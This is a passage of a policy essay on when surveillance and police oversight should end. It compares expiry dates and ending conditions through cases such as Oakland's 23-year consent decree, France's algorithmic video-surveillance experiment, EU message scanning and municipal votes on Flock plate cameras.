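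Pohle (2019), in *Freiheitsbestandsanalyse statt ÜGR*, had already objected that the term overstated what the method could do. He was right about the single total, but the first two rows are useful without any weights. They show that German police intercepted less after 2012 but nearly doubled their use of traffic data over the whole period. Someone reviewing either power alone would probably have missed this. The count covers only the burden, so legislators would still need separate evidence of how much crime the orders prevented.

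The coalition that took office in Germany in 2021 promised a total account of surveillance and an independent commission on freedom. A year later, the coalition had not settled the account's form or scope, according to Gerson (2022) in *Wunsch und Wirklichkeit einer sog. „Überwachungsgesamtrechnung“*. The coalition broke up in November 2024.

### Whether reviews become a ritual

Sceptics argue that reviews become a ritual in which the reviewer writes a report, the minister acknowledges it, and the function continues as before. Lord Carlile's reports on section 44 fit this description well, and an expiry date seems the obvious remedy. The Sunset Advisory Commission says about 80% of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. Australia's parliament, by contrast, for years did not act on most of Walker's recommendations on ASIO's special powers.

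The comparison exaggerates the effect of the expiry date. Ten of the twelve people who approve the Texas recommendations are legislators, who know what their colleagues will accept, and many of the recommendations concern data systems or contracts. Walker, by contrast, was an outsider asking a government to give up security powers.

Texas also offers a fairer test of whether an expiry date makes legislators more likely to adopt a review's recommendations. The law requires regular sunset reviews of some bodies without threatening to close them. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct, for example, "is subject to review" but "is not abolished", in the wording of a bill before the Texas Legislature. The same staff therefore review bodies with and without an expiry date. If legislators adopted far more of the recommendations for bodies that could close, that would be good evidence that the date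 has an effect. The overall adoption rate of 80% does not separate the two groups.

The phone records programme offers more direct evidence. While it was secret from the public, Section 215 had an expiry date, but nobody had publicly examined what the programme achieved. The board published such an examination in January 2014, but bulk collection ended only after Section 215 next came up for renewal, in June 2015. Because the leaks and the courts also played a part, the case does not show how much the board's findings contributed.

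Some reviews have succeeded without an expiry date. Britain cut the maximum time police could hold travellers for questioning at ports from nine hours to six after Anderson and others raised concerns, and the Australian law on journalists had no expiry date either. In both cases the government could make a concession and keep the main power. An expiry date is likely to matter more when a reviewer recommends ending a power that its users want to keep.

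A legislature could tie renewal to review by barring renewal until an independent body has reported. If Congress had required a report from a Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board with at least three members before renewing Section 702, a president who emptied the board would have put his own surveillance power at risk. But such a rule would give anyone who wanted to end a useful power a reason to obstruct the review. A useful power could also lapse through neglect, as with preventive arrest in Canada.

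## Oversight that ends when conditions are met

With an ending condition, lawmakers try to decide in advance when oversight should stop, whereas an expiry date forces a decision by a set date, regardless of how the harm has changed. In the invented city, the bylaw would require the cameras to be switched off after three years in a row with fewer than five recorded armed robberies.

That wording still doesn't specify who confirms the count. The police chief would be a poor choice, because he would lose a unit of twelve officers if robberies stayed low. The wording also doesn't cover near misses. If police record three robberies, then two, then five, someone has to decide whether the three years start again, and that person will have about as much power as a council voting on a renewal. American judges have dealt with such problems for decades while supervising police departments that had violated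 residents' rights.

### How a police consent decree works

Since 1994 the US Justice Department has been able to sue police departments for a "pattern or practice" of unlawful conduct. Most cities negotiate instead of going to trial. If a judge enters the agreement as a court order, it becomes a consent decree, and the judge can hold the city in contempt for breaking it. The Justice Department's *Review of the Use of Monitors in Civil Settlement Agreements* (2021) contrasts consent decrees with out-of-court settlements, which the government can enforce only by suing for breach of contract.

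A judge has no staff to read hundreds of complaint files, so the two sides usually choose a monitor, whom the court approves and the city pays. The monitor's team samples files, attends meetings and reports on whether the department has met each requirement. The parties can ask the judge to end the decree when they think the department has complied. The monitor, whose job depends on the decree continuing, supplies most of the evidence for the judge's decision.

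### Oakland's 51 tasks

A private lawsuit put Oakland's police under court supervision. In it, 119 people alleged in 2000 that four officers, known as the Riders, had beaten them, planted evidence or arrested them falsely. KALW's *After 23 years, federal oversight ends for OPD* (2026) reports that the city settled for nearly $11 million and agreed to 51 reforms. The agreement took effect in January 2003 and gave the city until 1 September 2005 to complete all the reforms. The court ended its supervision on 29 September 2026.

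The conditions were unusually exact. One task required the department to complete at least 85% of its misconduct investigations within 180 days. The City of Oakland's *NSA Tasks and Subtasks for OPD as of June 2025* (2025) even specifies how long an investigator must keep handwritten notes.

Jim Chanin, one of the plaintiffs' two lawyers, said that for the first nine years the city "did absolutely nothing, hoping we would go away", according to KTVU's *Judge ends federal oversight over Oakland PD after 23 years* (2026). The agreement was extended three times, and the two sides cut the number of tasks under regular monitoring to 22 in 2010 and 13 in 2011. In 2012 the plaintiffs asked the judge to hand the department to a receiver. The sides settled on a compliance director, who could give the police orders even on matters outside the 51 tasks. The May 2015 *Order Modifying Monitoring Plan*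 from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls the post unprecedented. Since 2014 Robert Warshaw had been both compliance director and monitor, so he was assessing reforms he had the power to direct.

| | Tasks met | Tasks not met |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 48 | Handling of complaints, police stops, consistent discipline |
| November 2019 | 44 | The same three, plus speed of investigations, two tasks on the use of force, and reviews of shootings |
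| May 2026 | 51 | None |
| September 2026 | 50 | Speed of investigations |

In 2015, Oakland had only three tasks left to complete and seemed close to the end of court oversight. But Judge Thelton Henderson required the city to show a full year of substantial compliance, along with evidence that the reforms were established firmly enough that the department would not relapse without supervision. He had good reason, since some tasks had gone in and out of compliance for years. But the second requirement had no numerical threshold, and a city cannot easily prove how its police would behave without supervision while they are still being supervised.

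Later events supported his caution. Kirkpatrick (2019), then Oakland's police chief, reports in *Informational Report on Negotiated Settlement Agreement Progress* that the court reopened the two tasks on force in November 2018. Auditors had found that officers were failing to report some uses of force, particularly when they pointed guns at people, so part of the recorded fall in force was due to underreporting. After the chief ordered retraining, reports rose immediately and substantially. If the court had relied on the earlier figures, it would have released Oakland partly because officers were underreporting force.

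In May 2022 Judge William Orrick, who had taken over the case, gave the city a final one-year test, which the city failed. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Extending Sustainability Period* (2023) that the court was "wrestling with the utility of its role" after twenty years. Warshaw found all 51 tasks complete in May 2026, and Orrick said he would close the case in September if the city stayed in compliance.

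In the first three months of 2026, the department finished 83% of its most serious misconduct investigations on time, just short of the 85% target. If there were 60 such cases, finishing one more on time would have met the target. The chief said that many of the late cases were complex police shootings and that he didn't want to sacrifice thorough work for a deadline. Chanin pointed out that the target already allows for some late cases. He and his colleague John Burris had proposed one more year under Oakland's civilian police commission, though both were willing to see the case end.

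Orrick ended the supervision anyway. "It's important for the federal court to get out of the way," he said. The department had improved greatly since late 2019, when it finished only about a third of these investigations on time, and another year of supervision because of one or a few late cases would have been hard to defend. But after 23 years of exact targets, the decision to end supervision rested on a judge's sense of proportion. Cat Brooks of the Anti Police-Terror Project read it as an admission that the department would never fully comply.

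### Why a long list is hard to finish

The number of tasks may explain some of the delay. Suppose each of 51 tasks has a 95% chance of staying in compliance for a whole year, independently of the others. The chance that all 51 do so in the same year is 0.95^51, or about 7%, so the department would wait an average of 14 years for a fully compliant year. If each task had a 98% chance, the average wait would still be nearly three years. Real tasks tend to fail together, because one scandal can affect several of them, so a fully compliant year is somewhat more likely than this calculation implies.

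A court can avoid most of the wait by ending oversight of each task separately, after a year of unbroken compliance with that task. The department with 95% reliability would then have an 88% chance of finishing the whole list within two years. Baltimore's decree, in force since 2017, works roughly this way. According to CBS News' *Baltimore police found compliant in several more sections of federal consent decree*, a judge ended three more sections in April 2026 after the police had complied with them for over a year.

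Retiring a task for good is also risky, because the court will not see a relapse. Henderson's 2015 order was a sensible compromise. The monitor stopped regular checks on a task after a year of compliance but could examine it again at any time, and a task that failed returned to active monitoring. The problem with unreported force came back before the court this way.

### Whether monitors profit from delay

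According to Kirkpatrick's figures, Oakland paid $2,892,930 for its monitor, its compliance director and their office between January 2017 and November 2019, or about $1 million a year. KQED reported an estimate of $1.5 million a year. *Oakland Leaders*, an article about complaints from city officials, put the contracts of Warshaw's firm at $4.4 million by the time it was published. A monitor paid by the year earns more the longer a department fails, and he has wide discretion to decide what counts as failure.

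The Oakland record doesn't show that Warshaw used that discretion to prolong the case. The city was already several years past its deadline when he arrived, and the failures he later reported included real scandals, such as misconduct by several officers with a young woman. He also certified full compliance in 2026, which put his income at risk. But a monitor could prolong a case without inventing failures, by looking harder as a department nears the end of oversight, and a record of true findings would not reveal that.

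We would learn more by comparing how long similar departments take to finish under monitors with flat fees and under monitors who bill by the hour. The Justice Department's 2021 review relied instead on more than 50 listening sessions, in which many people urged it to dispel the perception that monitoring was becoming a "cottage industry". The reviewers took no position on whether the perception was accurate, but recommended 19 changes, which the attorney general accepted. Future decrees were to:

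- cap the monitor's fees each year, possibly with a cap that depends on the city's progress;
- have the judge evaluate the monitor after two or three years before reappointing him;
- stop a lead monitor from working on several cities at once;
- hold a hearing after no more than five years, at which the city could show that it had complied and ask to leave all or part of the decree.

The hearing adds a review clause to a decree that ends when conditions are met. It guarantees that somebody will ask why the decree is still in force, but the decree continues if the city cannot show compliance. The fee cap limits what a monitor can earn in a given year, but he still has a financial incentive to prolong the job. A fixed payment for the whole job would remove that incentive but give him a reason to certify compliance too early.

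Chanin conceded that the monitor's pay was substantial, but told KTVU that he would rather spend the money on a monitor than on the family of someone the police had killed or wounded. The fall in payouts reported in KTVU's *Oakland police payouts for misconduct plummet in last 5 years* supports part of his case. But Michael Rains, a lawyer for the officers, denied that the oversight had made the city safer and would have spent the money on more police. The fall in payouts is encouraging, but without a comparison city we can't tell how much of it the monitor caused.

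### Police conduct during and after supervision

Studies of several departments suggest that supervision helps while it lasts. *Police Consent Decrees and Section 1983 Civil Rights Litigation* (Zachary Powell, Michele Bisaccia Meitl and John Worrall, 2017) examined federal civil rights lawsuits in 23 jurisdictions and estimated that decrees reduced the risk of such lawsuits by between a fifth and just over a third. Li Sian Goh's *Going Local* (2020) compared police killings across departments with different kinds of federal intervention. Agreements with a court-appointed monitor were associated with about 29% fewer killings, but she found no clear reduction where there was no monitor.

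Decrees were not assigned at random in either study. The Justice Department investigates police departments when they are at their worst, and some would have improved anyway. Cities that accept a monitor may also differ from those that avoid one. Goh's comparison of the two kinds of agreement addresses part of this problem, because federal investigators had intervened in both groups.

Counts of force are harder to interpret, because a decree usually makes officers report force they would previously have left out, as Oakland's retraining did. In 2015 the *Washington Post* and the television programme *Frontline* obtained usable figures from ten departments that had been under federal agreements. Recorded use of force rose during and after the agreements in five departments and stayed level or fell in the other five. The increases may reflect fuller reporting. Lawsuits and deaths are better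 measures, because the police have less control over whether they come to light.

The Trump administration has argued that decrees make cities less safe. Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer's *Policing the Police* (2020) gives this claim some support, although it covers federal investigations, which come before any decree. Most investigations were followed by less crime. But five investigations, including those in Baltimore and Chicago, followed widely publicised incidents. Devi and Fryer estimated that these five led to almost 900 extra homicides over two years, probably because officers sharply reduced their contact with the public.

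Less evidence exists on what happens after court oversight ends. The Justice Department's review cites a 2005 Vera Institute study of Pittsburgh, which called that city's decree a success story. It also cites a 2009 Harvard study of Los Angeles, which found that serious force and serious crime both fell and public satisfaction rose. The Los Angeles study took place while the decree was still in force, so it could not test whether the gains would last. Joshua Chanin, a scholar of public administration, examined later years in *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (2015). He found that departments generally made the required changes under supervision but had trouble sustaining them afterwards, though results varied by city.

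Several years after Michael Bromwich stopped monitoring Washington, D.C.'s police department in 2008, the city's auditor hired him to review it again. In *The Durability of Police Reform* (2016), he and his colleagues found that most of the reform policies were still in place, but that the quality of investigations into officers' use of force had declined. As a former monitor, Bromwich may have been inclined to find that monitoring was needed, though reporting a general collapse would have made that case more strongly.

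The best evidence that gains fade after oversight ends comes from schools, where courts have used similar orders to end racial segregation. *Brown Fades* (2012), by Sean Reardon and colleagues, compared more than 200 school districts that courts released between 1991 and 2009 with districts still under orders. Segregation gradually increased in the released districts relative to the others. Courts released the districts in different years, so a single national event is unlikely to explain the increase. But the size of the effect may not carry over to policing, because a school board can redraw attendance zones more easily than a police chief can undo years of training.

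If gains fade, a court has to choose between staying indefinitely and leaving someone else in charge. The 2021 review recommended gradually transferring the monitoring to the city. In Oakland, the volunteer police commission took over. In May 2026, four months before the court left, CBS News' *Historic federal monitoring of Oakland Police Department nearing its end* reported that a draft city budget would cut the commission's funding by almost $1 million.

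### When politics decides

An ending condition works only if officials enforce it. In May 2025 the Justice Department moved to drop proposed decrees with Louisville and Minneapolis, which the previous administration had negotiated after police killed Breonna Taylor and George Floyd. In *The U.S. Department of Justice's Civil Rights Division Dismisses Biden-Era Police Investigations*, the department accused the earlier investigators of treating statistical disparities as proof of intentional discrimination. Judges dismissed both cases before either decree took effect, so supervision never began. The dismissals removed two early chances to test the 2021 rules.

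Louisville Public Media's *Judge tosses out federal police reform plan for Louisville* (2026) reports that the Justice Department, while still under President Biden, refused to give Judge Benjamin Beaton further data on the alleged violations. He concluded that the two sides had not connected the reforms to specific facts. This was a fair criticism, because a court cannot tell when a harm has ended if nobody has specified the harm. Louisville has since hired a monitor and adopted its own plan with many of the same reforms, but no court can enforce that plan.

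Existing decrees are harder to drop because a judge has to agree. In February 2026, Cleveland and the Justice Department jointly asked Judge Solomon Oliver to end a 2015 decree. The city had spent $60 million on the oversight by 2022, according to The Marshall Project's *Federal Oversight of Police Has Cost Cleveland Millions. What’s Changed?* (2022). Oliver refused because the city had still not complied in several areas. News 5 Cleveland's *Judge rules federal oversight of Cleveland must continue for two more years* reports that supervision will last until at least October 2028.

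The two sides in Cleveland had stopped opposing each other. A court normally relies on the plaintiff to object if the defendant exaggerates its progress, but a Justice Department that dislikes decrees has no reason to object. Residents who benefited from the decree had no say in the joint request, so they depended on the judge. In Oakland, by contrast, the plaintiffs' lawyers represented people the police had harmed, and their position stayed the same when the president changed.

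School desegregation cases show that oversight can end without anyone checking whether the condition was met. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that a court may release a district that has complied in good faith and removed the traces of past discrimination as far as practicable. In September 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced the dismissal of more than fifty desegregation cases that had been open for over half a century. A watchdog group then found that in at least 18 cases the department had supported dismissal without first asking the court whether the district had ended its discriminatory practices, according to CBS News' *Justice Department terminates some school desegregation cases* (2026). Because nobody asked, we can't tell whether a given district met the condition decades ago and was supervised for far too long, or never met it and was released too soon.

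The main advantage of a condition over a date is that it follows the harm more closely. Supporters of the oversight can weaken that advantage by raising the standard each time the target gets near, and opponents can weaken it by declaring success without checking. A legislature can make both harder by fixing the measure at the start, giving the decision to someone with no stake in the result, and requiring a published finding whether or not the condition is met. It could also set a date after which, if the condition is still unmet, supporters have to show why the oversight still justifies its burden.

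### Meta and the end of the pandemic emergency

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let an outside organisation determine when its emergency rule would end. During the coronavirus pandemic it removed posts that made any of about 80 false claims, such as that the disease did not exist. Its policy let it remove false health claims during a public health emergency if they were likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. Meta had taken down more than 25 million posts by July 2022, when it asked the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts it created to review its content decisions, whether to continue. It proposed milder options, including labelling posts, showing them to fewer people and sending them to fact-checkers.

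The board answered on 20 April 2023 in *Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*. Because Meta insisted on one policy for the whole world, the board advised it to keep removing the posts for as long as the World Health Organization's global emergency lasted. It also told Meta to immediately start reassessing each of the 80 claims, to publish information about government requests to remove posts, and to prepare for the end of the emergency. The World Health Organization declared the emergency over on 5 May. In June Meta announced that it would stop applying the rules globally but would still enforce them in countries with their own emergency declarations.

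The rule ended within about six weeks of the event, while Oakland's supervision ended 21 years after its deadline. The Geneva officials who made the declaration had nothing to gain from Facebook deleting more or fewer posts, and anyone could check whether they had made it. Meta also seems to have wanted to end the rule, since it had raised the question ten months earlier. Moderation cost it money and drew political attacks, so it had little reason to look for signs that the danger persisted.

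However, the condition was not closely tied to the harm. The World Health Organization was judging whether the disease still required an emergency response by many countries, but a false post about vaccines could lead someone to refuse vaccination on 6 May as easily as on 4 May. The organization could also have kept the emergency in force for reasons unrelated to Facebook, and some of the 80 claims would then have stayed banned after they had become harmless or open to reasonable debate. The board's advice to reassess each claim was meant to correct for this, but the emergency ended only fifteen days later.

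In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Fact-checking was one of the milder measures Meta had asked the board to consider. No emergency declaration governed the programme, and Meta could end it without anyone certifying that the harm had passed.

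## Monitoring carried out by AI

Moderating posts cost Meta money, which gave it a reason to stop. A shortage of officers once ended a lot of police monitoring too. A chief who assigns five officers to watch one suspect cannot use them on anyone else, so she will probably move them if the suspect does nothing for a month, even though no law requires it. With software that watches everyone, she doesn't have to make that choice, and the monitoring can continue for years without anyone deciding that it is still worth doing.

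### The price of following someone

Bankston and Soltani's 2014 paper *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* estimated what US police spent per hour to track one person by different methods. A covert pursuit on foot cost $250 an hour, assuming five agents at $50 each, as TelecomTV explains. A pursuit by car cost $275. Tracking a phone over several weeks could cost as little as four cents an hour, Digital Trends reported. In the Supreme Court case that prompted the study, police had tracked a man's car with a GPS device for 28 days. At these rates, following him by car for that long would have cost about $185,000, and tracking his phone about $27.

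Soltani and Bankston proposed, based on these figures, that courts should treat a new technique as a breach of a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance would cost without it (summarised in Soltani, 2014, *The Cost of Surveillance*). Police would then normally need a warrant. The rule is easy to apply, but the tenfold threshold is arbitrary, and requiring a warrant to track one suspect does little to limit a system that records everybody.

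In 2026, League City, a suburb of Houston, was paying $175,000 a year for 55 cameras that read number plates, according to FOX 26's *League City Flock camera vote*. That is about $20 an hour for the whole network, less than half the hourly cost Bankston and Soltani assumed for one agent. The comparison is rough, because the price leaves out officers' time and each camera sees a car only as it passes. But the cameras record every driver, and police can choose afterwards whom to look for.

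In 2014, people still had to study whatever the police collected. Software now does part of that work too, scanning video and alerting a person when something looks wrong. This lowers the running cost used in the keep-or-end condition, so a function with very little benefit can meet that condition unless someone also counts the burden, which grows with the number of people watched.

If a city can switch its monitoring software back on within a day, switching it off is less risky than disbanding a trained unit, so officials have less excuse for refusing a trial withdrawal.

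### France's Olympic experiment

France authorised algorithmic video surveillance in a law of 19 May 2023, as an experiment for the 2024 Paris Olympics that would end in March 2025. The software could analyse footage of sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, and of the transport serving them. A decree listed eight things it could look for:

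- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles moving against the flow
- people or vehicles in closed areas
- someone on the ground after a fall
- sudden crowd movements
- overcrowding
- fires

The software alerted a human operator, who decided what to do. The law banned facial recognition, the use of other biometric data and automatic matching with police files, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026). In *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which reviews French laws before they take effect, approved these provisions with several reservations about how officials could apply them.

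An evaluation committee reported in early 2025 that the software's performance varied greatly. It did best at spotting people in closed areas and movement in the wrong direction. Socialist senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie summarized the weaker results in a debate covered by Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*, saying that the software did not work on crowd movements or weapons and was uneven on abandoned objects. She opposes the technology, but the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, claimed only that it had proved itself in various situations. He called it an indispensable aid for operators who have to watch many screens.

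The French Senate found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. This is a common outcome when a trial depends on rare events happening by chance. People enter closed areas every day, so a few months of footage can test that detector well, but people rarely bring guns to concerts. The organisers could have tested the rarer cases by having actors carry dummy weapons and leave bags unattended, and by stating in advance how many the software had to detect.

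Parliament first tried to extend the experiment through a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out that extension on 24 April 2025 because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group, noted in a later case. The Council ruled only on procedure, so ministers could try again with a more suitable bill, and they used the one for the 2030 Winter Games in the Alps. *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) sought to delete the extension, but a committee rejected it in December 2025. A member who supported the extension told an Assemblée nationale committee that the 2023 law had come too late to prepare properly for the Paris Games, especially for this experiment, but added that an experiment was not meant to go on forever. Parliament set a new end date of 31 December 2027.

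In May 2026 the Senate voted to move that date again, to the end of 2030, and the change became law on 18 August as part of a wide-ranging security act known as RIPOST. The act also extends the experiment from events to buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to attack. The Constitutional Council limited each permit for permanently threatened sites to three months, but officials can renew it. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) argues that they could keep renewing it for as long as they think the threat persists, which would make the surveillance almost permanent. The group also points out that nobody yet knows whether the evaluation committee will continue.

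By mid-October 2026 the interior ministry had apparently not published the list of eligible buildings. The software still could not lawfully analyse protest marches. The limits have some force in court. On 30 January France's highest administrative court ruled that no law allowed the city of Nice to analyse its camera footage systematically with algorithms, so cities cannot simply copy the national experiment.

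The law has nevertheless extended the end date by almost six years and widened the system, without new evidence that the weak detectors work. The Winter Games are a plausible reason to keep some of the system but a poor reason to keep all eight detectors under one date, because Parliament could have renewed the ones that had performed well and let the others lapse.

### Permission to scan private messages

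The European Union's permission for companies to scan private messages expired on schedule, but the EU restored it less than four months later. Services such as webmail and chat had searched users' messages for child sexual abuse material for years. They compared images with digital fingerprints of known material, and some used AI to detect new images or signs that an adult was grooming a child. In December 2020, a change in EU law brought these services under strict confidentiality rules, which made the scanning unlawful. Regulation 2021/1232 exempted them until August 2024, while governments and the European Parliament worked on permanent rules. When they failed to agree, they extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

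The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (November 2025) evaluated the exemption. *Chat control evaluation report*, by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who opposes the scanning, quotes it at length. According to Breyer, providers made 708,894 reports in 2024, but the Commission could not establish a clear link between reports and convictions. The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to determine definitively whether the exemption was proportionate, but added that there were "no indications" that it was not.

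Breyer calls this an argument from ignorance, and he is right that missing data cannot justify a permanent law, but they do not show that the scanning is useless either. Germany and Spain, among others, did not supply usable figures on convictions, and a report that leads police to rescue a child may be very valuable even if nobody is convicted. The Council, which represents the member governments, says the reports help rescue victims and prosecute offenders (Bicer, 2026, *EU reinstates temporary rules allowing online child abuse detection*), but governments that believe this had several years to collect the figures.

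The evidence on accuracy is just as thin. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported error rates of 20% in 2023 and 13% in 2024 in detecting new images and grooming. Microsoft said its data were insufficient to calculate a rate. Breyer, citing German police and a former commissioner, gives a much higher range of 50% to 75%. Companies and police may count errors differently, since an image can violate a platform's rules without being illegal.

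Error rates also change when the harm does. Suppose software scans a million messages, catches 90% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand:

| | 1,000 abusive messages | 100 abusive messages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 900 | 90 |
| False alerts | 999 | 1,000 |
| All alerts | 1,899 | 1,090 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 8% |

The abuse has fallen by 90%, but the alerts have fallen by only 43%, and most of the remaining alerts are false. Unlike the students in Levari's experiments, software does not lower its standard as cases become rare, but an official who counts unchecked alerts will still think the harm has fallen much less than it has. The count can also overstate a decline. Reports concerning the EU fell by 30% in 2024, largely because messaging services adopted end-to-end encryption, which prevents them from reading what users send.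 The drop in reports is therefore weak evidence of how much abuse took place.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exemption for two more years, to April 2028. On 11 March Parliament voted 458 to 103 for a shorter and narrower extension. Governments insisted on the Commission's version, and Agence Europe (2026) reported that talks broke down five days later. On 26 March Parliament rejected the extension 311 to 228, and the exemption lapsed on 3 April.

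The centre-right EPP Group, the largest in Parliament, said that the lapse legally barred platforms from flagging abuse and created an "unprecedented online blind spot". But CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* reports that several companies had said before the deadline that they would continue voluntary action. If they did, they acted without the exemption's protection, and the blind spot was smaller than critics of the lapse feared. As with Section 702, the lapse was therefore a poor test of the monitoring. Even a drop in reports would have proved little, because the scanning produces the reports.

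Governments then brought the exemption back through a procedure that favoured them. European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) explains that at second reading, Parliament needed an absolute majority of 360 members to reject or amend the governments' text. The 311 votes that had defeated the extension in March would not have been enough in July. On 9 July, however, members did reach the required majority to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that the old exemption let companies scan a message on the user's device before encrypting it, but the new one does not. France objected to the breadth of this exclusion but accepted it to avoid further delay, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

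The new permission runs until 3 April 2028. To improve the evidence, the regulation, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), also requires companies to report their error rates, the number of cases they identify and the outcome of users' complaints. They must report within six months and then every January, in a common machine-readable format. They must delete data once they no longer need them, and in any case within 12 months of detecting suspected abuse.

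Neither side is happy with another temporary measure. Nathalie Meurens of the European Child Sexual Abuse Legislation Advocacy Group told AFP that "temporary measures cannot become the norm". She wants a durable law so that protection doesn't depend on the next deadline. *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026), by EDRi, a network of privacy groups, mocks a "temporary" measure that has lasted more than five years. Breyer would prefer undercover police work against actual suspects and the removal of abuse material from public websites. These alternatives would intrude on far fewer people but might not find an abuser who only sends private messages.

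### Plate cameras and the votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in League City voted 54% to 46% for their police to stop using license plate cameras. The vote was advisory, but the council had promised in October to remove the cameras if voters rejected them. Most of the fixed plate cameras in the news come from Flock Safety, which has more than 100,000 across the United States.

*Texas Voters Rejected Flock Plate Readers, but the Mayor Wanted Them Covered* (2026), from the conservative outlet PJ Media, reports that police had defended the cameras by saying they aided 305 investigations in 12 months, including homicides and robberies. That is about $570 per investigation, which would be cheap if the cameras had solved the cases. But "aided" can mean anything from identifying a killer to confirming what a detective already knew. To judge the cameras' value, voters would have needed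 to know how many of the 305 cases police would have solved without them.

Both candidates for mayor, Nick Long and his opponent, considered the cameras useful. But Long, who was re-elected, had admitted he was not convinced the city knew how to stop other agencies from abusing its system. Such cameras have been abused elsewhere. Infobae's *Los votantes de una ciudad de Texas ordenaron apagar las cámaras* (2026) describes an officer in east Texas who went to prison for using them to stalk a former partner. In March, the council in Ithaca, New York, voted to end its contract, citing proven cases of federal agents using the system without the city's permission.

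When League City shut down its Flock license plate cameras, the parts of the monitoring system were fairly easy to tell apart. Workers began covering the cameras with bags on 5 November, which stopped collection. The police system deletes records after 30 days unless officers have kept them as evidence, and the same limit covers data already shared with other agencies. Logs of officers' searches are kept longer, which is sensible because they can reveal misuse. The contract was harder to end. FOX 26's *League City to remove Flock license plate cameras* reports that the council told the city manager to seek early termination, refuse renewal or negotiate a way out, and to move any leftover money to other safety measures.

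A contract that expires can work like a sunset clause, because continuing it requires someone to approve more spending. By TechCrunch's count, at least ten local governments and police departments had cut or limited their ties with Flock since the summer. Cleveland extended its contract but restricted searches related to immigration, so renewal gave the city a chance to bargain. This works only if elected officials decide whether to renew, and Adam Schwartz of EFF says many police departments buy the service themselves with little supervision from their councils.

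In August Flock also cut the standard retention period for new customers from 30 days to seven and began requiring a case code for searches. Senator Josh Hawley put the network's volume at more than 20 billion scans a month, according to *Midterm voters reject Flock surveillance cameras amid privacy concerns* in The Post Millennial, another conservative outlet. If every customer kept data for 30 days, police could search about 20 billion scans at any time. With a seven-day limit, they could search fewer than five billion. The shorter limit makes it much harder to reconstruct someone's habits, but it leaves less data for a detective who learns of a burglary two weeks after it happened.

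French police began a two-year experiment with license plate readers in 2007, and the government made the readers permanent in 2009, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST, quand Nuñez attaque* (2026). The 2026 act lets the state keep plate data for a year and lets police search past movements even without a judicial investigation.

Other American votes went further than League City's. York, Maine, banned plate readers immediately and required a public vote before officials could introduce any new surveillance technology. Pflugerville, Texas, wrote a duty to regulate such technology into its city charter. Residents of Conroe, Texas, will vote on a ban in May 2027. FOX 26's *Conroe voters to decide fate of Flock license plate cameras* (2026) quotes an organiser who said the proposal was deliberately broad, so that the city could not just replace Flock with another company. The mayor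 correctly objects that the proposal reaches well beyond Flock, but a ban limited to one vendor would be easy to avoid.

Arizona adopted a proper sunset clause for speed and red-light cameras when 61% of voters approved Proposition 319. Cities without these cameras by the end of 2026 cannot add them, and cities that have them must ask local voters for permission to keep them, then again every ten years. If voters refuse, the city must remove the cameras within 90 days. ABC15's *Arizona voters will decide the future of photo enforcement cameras* reports that the city of Mesa credits its cameras with lowering average speeds in school zones by five miles an hour. If that is accurate, a city that votes no may put children at greater risk to relieve drivers of a modest burden. Drivers outnumber the children who walk to school, and those children can't vote. Mesa could test the cameras' effect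 before its vote, which ABC15 expects in November 2027, by switching off a few randomly chosen school-zone cameras and publishing the speeds.

### Expiry built into the technology

A rule in a law or a contract depends on somebody remembering to apply it. Engineers can instead make the system stop by default, so that a person has to act to keep it running. The invented city could do this in several ways with its number-plate cameras:

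| Built-in expiry | What it prevents | What an administrator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The system deletes each record after 30 days | A file that grows because nobody clears it | Lengthen the period, label records as evidence or copy them elsewhere |
| An officer's access ends after 90 days | Searches by people who have changed jobs or finished a case | Renew everyone's access in bulk |
| The software stops each year unless it passes a new test | Outdated software that has become unreliable | Choose an easy test or reinstall an older version |

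These devices work well against neglect, which keeps a lot of monitoring going. They also reduce the uneven blame described earlier, because no official has to order each deletion and defend it afterwards. They are much weaker against an administrator who wants the monitoring to continue, because whoever sets the retention period can usually extend it from 30 days to 3,000.

The city can make deletion harder to reverse by encrypting each day's records with a different key and destroying the key after 30 days. The records then become unreadable in both the main file and the backups, unless someone has kept a copy of the key. But an officer who downloaded the readable records before then would still have them, so the city would also need to limit and log downloads.

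Time limits on monitoring are harder to evade when the people who run the system can't issue its permits. AI cameras could require a digital permit signed by a court, with an end date that the police cannot alter. France could enforce its three-month limit by having the software check for a valid permit before it analyses any video. An administrator might still bypass the check or turn back the system's clock. An outside auditor who receives a copy of every change to the settings would have a good chance of noticing, as long as the administrator cannot edit that copy.

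An annual test needs similar independence. The vendor should not know which footage the tester will use, and the tester should replace it regularly, because software that worked in summer may misread people in winter coats. Each detector should pass or fail separately. Then the French software could still have been used to detect people in closed areas after losing its authorization to detect weapons, without anyone in Parliament having to propose the change. The tester would still have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, which depends on what operators do with an alert. A false alarm wastes a few seconds if an operator only looks at a screen, but it could get someone killed if it sends armed police into a crowd.

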